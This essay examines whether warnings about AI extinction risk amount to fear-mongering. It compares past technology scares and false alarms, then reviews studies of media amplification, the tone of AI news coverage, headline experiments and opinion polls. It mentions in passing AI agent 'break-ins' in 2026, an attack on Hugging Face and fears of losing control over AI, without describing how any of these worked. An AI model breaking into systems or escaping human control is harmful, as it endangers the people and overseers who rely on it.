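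Earlier fears about technology faded, but that doesn't show they were wrong. On Orben's account, people stopped worrying about each technology because a newer one came along, and research did little to reassure them. She writes that seriously harmful technologies may not exist yet, but that it is only a matter of time before they do. By the time researchers can prove harm, society may depend on a technology too much to change it easily, so she suggests that governments act on early evidence and adjust their policies as more comes in. In a later report in Science, she and a colleague warned that research on digital harms still moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account.

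Orben's main cases also differ from superintelligence because they mostly concern outsiders who worried about what a popular pastime was doing to children. Radio engineers did not resign to warn that radio might kill everyone. The cycle fits the worry about teenagers and chatbots much better than it fits the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) gives a very different history. It describes 14 hazards, most of them now notorious. The first reports of radiation injuries, for example, date from 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. The volume covers only early warnings that governments had failed to act on, so it can't show how often warnings are right. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found no suitable ones.

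In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist.

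| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four of the alarms that really were false were American. In one, the government required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that is irrelevant in humans. In another, it was slow to approve irradiated food. In a third, it had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a blight destroyed much of the crop, which did not happen.

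The fourth was the swine flu programme of 1976. A virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919 made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among the vaccinated.

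Ford's decision was still defensible. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so a $135 million programme that prevented half of such a loss would have paid for itself if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent. A better criticism is that officials never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to stockpile the vaccine and wait to use it until the virus reappeared. The scientists who raised the alarm were wrong, but they had evidence, so they were not fear-mongers.

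Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that people who complain of false alarms are often mistaken. The 88 cases are a sample of complaints, so a scare that faded without complaint had little chance of being included. Under their definition, even a baseless scare on the list did not count as a false alarm unless regulators had acted. The false claim that a vaccine causes autism, for instance, is listed as an unregulated alarm, although it led many parents to refuse the vaccine.

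In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) raised a different objection to an earlier version of the study. He said it labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, partly by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The 2013 list does contain some odd verdicts. It classes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators consider it safe in normal amounts. It also excludes nuclear power from the false alarms partly because nuclear electricity is expensive, which is not what people feared after the accident at Three Mile Island.

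### Four warnings that ended differently

None of the following warnings is among the 88.

**In vitro fertilisation.** In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's research on IVF. Leon Kass, the bioethicist who later defended repugnance as a moral guide, argued that trying IVF would be unethical because the children might be born damaged. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978, and more than ten million have been born since. Experience resolved the fear about the babies' health, and most of the public came to accept the treatment. Some religious people still object that IVF destroys embryos, which is a moral objection that healthy births could not resolve.

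**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, in case they created a dangerous microbe. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could use insulin made by modified bacteria. The caution did little to hold back research because scientists could learn from small, contained experiments and loosen the rules as they went. AI developers could copy this approach only if weaker systems are a good guide to how stronger ones will behave.

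**Leaded petrol.** In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and doctors such as Alice Hamilton warned that the exhaust would poison the public. A government committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban, and industry-funded scientists dominated the research for decades. In 1960 a sceptic could have described the warning as an old scare that had come to nothing, because the harm was slow and spread across millions of people. By the time Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021, lead had damaged children's brains worldwide. Herbert Needleman and David Gee wrote a chapter on the case in the European Environment Agency's second volume.

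The year 2000 problem arose because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and so might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. That could be because the repairs worked or because the danger was small all along.

The best evidence that some Y2K warnings were exaggerated is that Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few problems. But they relied less on old software and could use fixes that suppliers had already written for other customers. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, where a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome. The warnings about AI may become just as hard to judge. If developers take expensive precautions and no catastrophe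 follows, some people will credit the precautions and others will say there was never any danger.

### How the choice of cases changes the base rate

Hansen and Tickner's list can yield very different false-alarm rates. Four of its 88 cases are false alarms, or about 5 percent, but only 28 of the other 84 are classed as real risks. If we count only those 28 and the four false alarms, the share is 4 out of 32, or 12.5 percent. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too raises it to 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. That is probably too high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If half of the 28 risks classed as real also turned out to be harmless, which is only a supposition, the share would rise to 29 out of 43, or 67 percent.

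Other lists are more one-sided. Nearly every scare in a history of novels, radio and comic books looks foolish today, and every warning in the agency's first volume was right. Both lists leave out most of the warnings people have ever given.

It is also hard to say which past cases resemble superintelligence. It could be grouped with other digital technologies, most of which have not caused the disasters people predicted. It could also be grouped with industrial products such as leaded petrol, whose makers had money at stake, or with nuclear weapons, which really could kill enormous numbers of people. Requiring a closer resemblance leaves fewer cases to count. The past record is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting an alarm, but it gives only a rough first estimate, which good evidence about AI systems should outweigh.

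### Why past survival is weak evidence

No technology has ever killed everyone, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if one had, nobody would be alive to know about it.

If civilisations on 1,000 planets each invent five technologies, and each technology has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 328 of the planets will survive all five. Nobody will be left on the other 672 to record what happened. Historians on the surviving planets will find that no technology has ever caused extinction there, and some may conclude that the sixth is safe, even though it has the same 20 percent chance of killing them.

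Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but could still sensibly suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence of safety.

Even so, survival isn't strong evidence that technology is safe. Suppose someone is evenly split between the view that technology never causes extinction and the view that each dangerous invention has the 20 percent chance above of causing it. If survival counts fully as evidence, surviving five such inventions raises the probability of the safe view from 50 to about 75 percent. That still leaves roughly a 5 percent chance that the next one kills everyone. If survival counts for nothing, the chance is 10 percent. Humanity has also had few tests of this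 kind, because for nearly all of its roughly 300,000 years it had no technology that could have destroyed it.

Smaller accidents are more informative because people survive to record them. Engineers learn about reactor safety from partial failures as well as meltdowns, and the AI break-ins of 2026 can be studied in the same way.

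## Whether the news makes AI look more dangerous

Most people who know about the AI break-ins of 2026 learned of them from the news or social media, after journalists, editors and other readers decided the story was worth passing on. Those decisions can make a danger look larger or smaller than it did to the people who investigated it.

### How alarm about a risk grows or fades

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public alarm and expense. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was unlikely to kill anyone but devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power.

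They borrowed their explanation from communications theory. An accident or a discovery gives off signals, which pass through "amplification stations" such as scientists, government agencies, the media, campaign groups and circles of friends. People at each station notice only some of the signals, interpret them, judge how much they matter, and pass on an altered message. This can weaken a signal as well as strengthen it. In the 1980s, for example, the public showed little interest in radon gas in homes or in driving without a seat belt, although both dangers were well documented.

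Heavy coverage can strengthen a signal even if every report is accurate. Public arguments between experts, dramatic language and loaded words, such as "dump" for a waste site, can also strengthen it. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring statements could cancel out frightening ones, even in balanced coverage.

An event also causes more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause much more lasting fear than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand trains, while the reactor accident suggests that nobody is in control. The attack on Hugging Face probably alarmed people because it also suggested a lack of control. Writing 38 years before Coxon left Anthropic, Kasperson and colleagues included resignations on grounds of conscience among such events, because they suggest to the public that managers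 are hiding something.

The alarm can also hurt businesses that had no part in the original problem. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but people around the world then cut their consumption of the cheese by more than a quarter, whoever had made it. The response can even increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

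Amplification can begin before journalists are involved. In 1984, amid intense public worry about food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused its study of the pesticide EDB on food and water, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were another significant source of EDB. The public therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air.

The theory is less useful for deciding whether a particular alarm is excessive. A writer for the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, asks whether amplification makes a risk "louder or riskier". Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, so their theory alone can't show that anyone is fear-mongering. In practice they used expert opinion as a yardstick. For instance, *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) contrasts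 experts' low estimates of some risks with the public's strong concern. Experts on superintelligence disagree too much for their opinion to serve as a yardstick. Researchers can still measure how negative the news about AI is, and how much of it concerns extinction.

### Negative words in headlines

Journalists have a commercial reason to emphasise bad news if it attracts readers. The best evidence that it does comes from Upworthy, a website known for stories that spread quickly on social media. Its editors tested headlines by showing different readers different versions for the same story. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015, in which readers saw headlines more than 205 million times.

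In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These are relative changes. On average, 1,390 of every 100,000 readers who saw a headline clicked on it, so adding a word such as "wrong" or "awful" would bring in about 32 more clicks.

Other features of a headline can affect clicks much more than the presence of a negative word. In one experiment, Upworthy tested four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. All four contained a negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 percent. Still, an editor who always keeps the headline with the most clicks will gradually choose more negative words, even without meaning to.

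Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the Upworthy archive, reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment of readers in 22 percent of its tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. A second team, which had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, also found that negative emotional words attracted clicks, and its result held without the affected tests.

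Robertson and colleagues had predicted that frightening words would attract readers, but these words slightly reduced clicks. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The experiments therefore support the idea that bad news attracts readers, but not that fear does.

Sharing may work differently, because people choose what to share with an audience in mind. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier research that linked fear and anger to sharing, and the title of a later study gives its result: *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*. A frightening article could therefore lose a few readers on a newspaper's own site but gain many more elsewhere.

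### The tone of AI coverage

If bad news sells, one might expect most news about AI to be grim. In the years that researchers have studied, it mostly wasn't.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had graduate students code 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of them, and costs in 37 percent. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used it tended to criticise it as hype.

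The average depends heavily on the Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits led in 58 percent of the Journal's articles but in 29 percent of the Post's. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead costs narrowly, at about 42 percent to 40 percent.

The tone also varied with whom journalists quoted. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed emphasised benefits 71 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for articles that quoted nobody with a stake. The sources may have influenced the journalists, but a reporter covering a product launch will call the maker, and one covering a scandal will call the critics.

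Negative coverage doesn't necessarily make AI look dangerous. The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of these articles, was that AI had limitations or didn't work well. Someone who read many of them might reasonably have worried less about superintelligence.

The most positive results come from *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, which classes 18.3 percent of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 as positive, 5.1 percent as negative and the rest as neutral. But headlines leave out most of an article's qualifications, and two of the five main themes were investment and market forecasts. A headline about a rising share price can count as positive even though it has no bearing on whether AI is safe.

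### Whether North American journalists single out AI

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to assess the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other topics.

Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1 percent of the North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. However, the share was even higher, at 40.8 percent, for North American articles about other subjects. They conclude that North American journalists are gloomy in general and do not single out AI.

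The researchers also had the models state the moral of each story about AI, then checked each moral for cautionary keywords such as "risk" or "safety". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere. When the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

Both results are weaker than they look. Piper and Pearman asked the models how each article portrayed AI, even for the comparison articles, which a search for "AI" had found but which were not about AI. The same search picked up articles about Air India. It isn't clear what a model's answer means for an article that barely mentions AI, so the 40.8 percent may not measure how gloomy other news was.

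Adjusting for negativity creates a different problem, because an article that warns of a dangerous AI system will probably portray AI negatively as a result. The adjustment therefore removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure, so the drop from 15.1 to 5.0 points doesn't show that general gloom explains most of the gap. The cautionary keywords also included "trust", "fairness" and "transparency", which don't express panic.

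The regional difference fits other research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of work on public attitudes, describes an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media, where national pride and optimism were common and mention of risks was almost entirely absent. A journalist who seems alarmist compared with that coverage might only be reporting the risks properly.

### How much of the news is about extinction

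*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o classified 16,312 of them, or 38 percent, as reporting at least one harm or risk. The researchers then sorted these articles by type of harm or risk, and an article could belong to more than one type.

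| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Breaches of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images of children |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water |

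About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3 percent of all the articles about AI. That share is more informative than its rank of fifth out of six, because the researchers began with 12 types and dropped those that GPT-4o recognised poorly. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so some subscription newspapers may be missing.

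Even so, the figures are relevant to Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms. Societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential ones in these years, so if talk of extinction did distract people, it was not because it dominated newspaper coverage. Articles about extinction could still have had more influence than their share suggests, for example if ministers paid more attention to them than to the rest.

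Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of their articles about harms compared with 6.8 percent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that when US outlets covered the failures and limits of AI systems, right-leaning ones stressed extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones stressed that the systems were unreliable. Only about 6 percent of the US articles came from right-leaning outlets, so a few outlets could account for much of this difference.

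Counting articles can also miss how they present the danger. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable but its effects as undecided. Magalhães argues that this served technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to resist AI altogether.

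Newspapers were writing about loss of control long before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a study of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. The most recent of these collections ends in July 2025, more than a year before the alarm of September 2026. Extinction was front-page news that month, so its share of coverage was probably much higher than 3 percent, but none of these studies can show how much higher or for how long.

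### "Something Big Is Happening"

All these studies count each article once, however many people read it. If a newspaper publishes 99 calm articles with 10,000 readers each and one alarming article with ten million, the alarming article is 1 percent of the coverage but about 91 percent of the reading. Social media makes such large differences in readership more likely, because one post can reach more people than most newspapers do.

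In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing tool, posted an essay, "Something Big Is Happening", that warned about unemployment rather than extinction. It had more than 60 million views within days, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'. The post goes viral* (2026). In Fortune's version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when few people took Covid seriously, and said what was coming would be much bigger than Covid.

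Shumer's evidence is strongest on his own work. He says he can describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished program. His evidence about lawyers comes from conversations, including one with the managing partner of a large firm. He concludes that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term, which goes well beyond this evidence. That conclusion could be called fear-mongering by the definition used here, but his account of his own job could not.

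He also told readers to respond "not with fear, but with curiosity", to pay for the best AI models and to practise with them for an hour a day. He ended by asking them to send the essay to someone they cared about, which would make them amplification stations in Kasperson's terms.

The press also drew attention to the essay. Fortune's headline warned that most people would be "blindsided". Nine days later the magazine published a reply by Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), who agreed that AI could now do long, complex tasks very quickly but called the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible. The reply may have calmed some readers, but it also gave the essay more coverage and added a public dispute. Kasperson and colleagues expected both to increase alarm.

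Social media does not always make AI look worse than newspapers do. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared descriptions of language models in healthcare across news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, and found that YouTube's tone was significantly more positive.

In the week of Shumer's essay, investors sold shares in one industry after another, including property services, for fear that AI would disrupt it next. The technology analyst Evans (2026) described these sales as "scare trades". The essay can't have started the selling, since it mentions that software companies had already lost $1 trillion in value.

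## Whether warnings change what people believe

Coxon's post and Shumer's essay reached huge audiences, but their reach doesn't show whether warnings create the public's fear. Researchers can test this by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group and comparing its answers with those of people who didn't see it.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments of this kind in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They wanted to check whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. The editors of Nature had made that charge in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

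Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the style was much the same across the three groups.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised the average rating for existential risks by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest kept the same rating. Reading five warnings in a row therefore changed people's beliefs, but only slightly. The question was also imprecise, since someone can think AI capable of ending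 humanity without expecting it to.

The experiments measured opinions in a single sitting, so they don't show whether the effect fades within days or builds up over months of similar news. Most participants had presumably heard the idea before, because the one-sentence statement on extinction was eight months old when the first experiment began. If so, Hoes and Gilardi mostly measured the effect of hearing the warning again, which may be smaller than the effect of hearing it for the first time.

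Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines also slightly raised the rating for present harms, by 0.18. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which does suggest distraction. But they had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the change was small, insignificant and in the opposite direction. People who had read about extinction still worried more about present harms.

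This is good evidence against Lennard's complaint as it applies to ordinary readers, but it doesn't settle whether the complaint holds for governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still affect funding and regulators' attention.

### How far one article moves its readers

An experiment using news articles about factory robots shows that readers can react strongly to an article without changing their minds much about its subject. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave each of 1,151 people in Germany one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. One article said serious injuries would fall by 30 percent, and its counterpart said they would rise by 30 percent. The others dealt with jobs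 and workers' autonomy.

Readers judged the gloomy articles to be far more frightening and cold-hearted than the cheerful ones. Their views of such robots in general differed much less. On scales from 0 to 100, the robots' benefits scored 62.8 on average after a gloomy article and 64.8 after a cheerful one, and their overall value scored 56.8 and 60.0. Safety moved most, from 55.8 to 61.4, which is about a third of the typical spread between respondents. (The paper labels this scale "perceived risks", but the numbers only make sense if a high score means safe.)

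Nobody in the experiment read a neutral article, so the gap could come from gloomy articles alarming people, cheerful ones reassuring them, or both. Either way, critics who judge a headline's influence by how frightening it sounds will probably overestimate that influence.

### Which messages campaigners found persuasive

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would get the public to demand rules for AI. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilise people. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

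Messages about jobs did best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. Respondents may simply have thought extinction was unlikely.

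The method can only rank messages against one another. Respondents had to pick the least compelling of four messages, even if they found all four compelling, or none. Nobody checked whether respondents' beliefs or behaviour changed afterwards. With three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower the whole theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been average.

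However, the team would have preferred a different result. They think the risk of extinction is real, and they write that early warnings of it moved them to act. If they are right about the public, extinction is a poor subject for anyone who wants to frighten people for gain, and a cynical campaigner would talk about jobs and children instead.

The research firm Engagious tested longer scripts on groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants. The client was probably not neutral, since the main finding is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails".

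In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the writers replaced this argument with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

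The writers had also made other changes, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting in the script that the danger sounds like science fiction. The incident may therefore not account for all of the improvement, and focus groups are too small to show how the country would react. Still, the participants were sensible to give an actual incident more weight than the word of people with something to sell.

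Engagious also found that people supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to frighten people about extinction to win support for those rules.

### An evening at Harvard

A full argument might change beliefs more than a headline, which gives readers very little information. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how opinions changed. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after.

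Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People chose from bands such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, so the median's rise from 50 to 70 percent was a move of only one band. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most often. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs and one lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show that experts react differently.

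These people were unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a very alarming title, and before Soares spoke they already put the risk at ten times the median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no comparison group, and some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Soares was both the speaker and one of the paper's two authors, though they acknowledge most of these limitations themselves.

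The results cast doubt on whether such talks have a lasting effect. The newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points on average. If arguments like Soares's usually did that and the effect lasted, people who had already heard many of them should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but Kestin and Soares found no significant difference in starting estimates. The effect may wear off, people who keep reading may also meet good counterarguments, or, with 89 volunteers, the result may be due to chance.

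The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This is worrying because an hour is a short time in which to become confident about the future of humanity, and it would be just as worrying if the speaker had been reassuring.

### What polls can and cannot show

Polls represent the public much better than a Harvard lecture audience does, but nobody controls what the respondents have heard. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (September 2026) took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans were accepting AI leaders' warnings. One poll can't show that, because it doesn't measure what the public thought before the warnings.

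*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But the poll gives little sign that the warnings made people more worried. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, before the resignation, and was 53 percent in the September poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables).

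The September release gives no earlier figure for the survival question, so the warnings could have raised that fear a lot or hardly at all. The flat result on daily life doesn't rule out a rise, because someone can find AI useful for writing emails and still fear that a later version will kill everyone.

A poll can also miss a real effect. Suppose 60 percent of adults heard the warnings, and the warnings made 5 percent of those adults go from unconcerned to concerned. The share of all adults who are concerned would rise by three points, which is about the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people. Even if the share rose by ten points, the warnings would be only one possible cause, because the public was also hearing about break-ins by AI agents.

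For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans twice, in February and March and again in June and July. The share of the full sample who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points. The September warnings came too late to affect either figure. But people can evidently turn against something that AI companies want to build near them without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

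Poll results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a much higher figure in its title, and Quinnipiac's figure, for a "potential" threat, is higher still. The polls were taken at different times, but a journalist could still choose among them to make the public look terrified or calm.

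A comment on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* gives one reason for the spread in poll results. When a pollster asks how concerned someone is about extinction, it isn't clear whether the answer should reflect how likely they think it is. A person who gives it a 1 percent chance could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned". Jain's poll also found that only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, so many of those who call extinction likely don't treat it as an emergency.

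Longer trends avoid some of these problems because the pollster repeats the same question. The table gives the percentage with the more negative view. Pew's figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and Gallup's come from its report with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026).

| Poll and answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
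| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44 | 55 (March), 53 (September) |

Pew's only large jump came between its surveys of mid-December 2022 and early August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The best-known warnings of extinction appeared in those months, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment in AI and the concern about it. On that view, ChatGPT caused both the warnings and the public's unease, which would have risen together even if nobody had listened to the warnings.

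Pew's figure then stayed level for three years, and Gallup's fell between 2023 and 2025, although the warnings continued throughout. This fits poorly with the idea that each new warning adds to the public's fear. Useful products may have been calming people at the same time, but if so, their effect at least offset that of the warnings.

The trend may be different for fear of extinction. In 2023, 46 percent of Americans in one YouGov poll and 43 percent in a later one were concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov; YouGov, 2023). This concern has since risen among liberals but not conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If warnings caused the rise, they persuaded only part of their audience.

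### Other possible causes of the fear

Films gave people a picture of dangerous AI long before any company issued a warning. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. The Engagious groups brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they heard about Hugging Face. But these films were just as familiar in 2022 as in 2023, so they can't by themselves explain why concern jumped. They may explain why people easily grasped the idea of a rogue machine once there was related news.

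Worry about jobs fits the recent figures better. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac's figure for daily harm rose by 11 points, and the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. Pew found that among adults under 30, general concern rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent.

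The pattern doesn't hold among people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell by nine points in those two years even though slightly more of them expected job losses. YouGov also found in 2025 that concern about extinction had risen since March while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Fear for jobs probably explains much of the general unease about AI, but it doesn't seem to explain worry about extinction.

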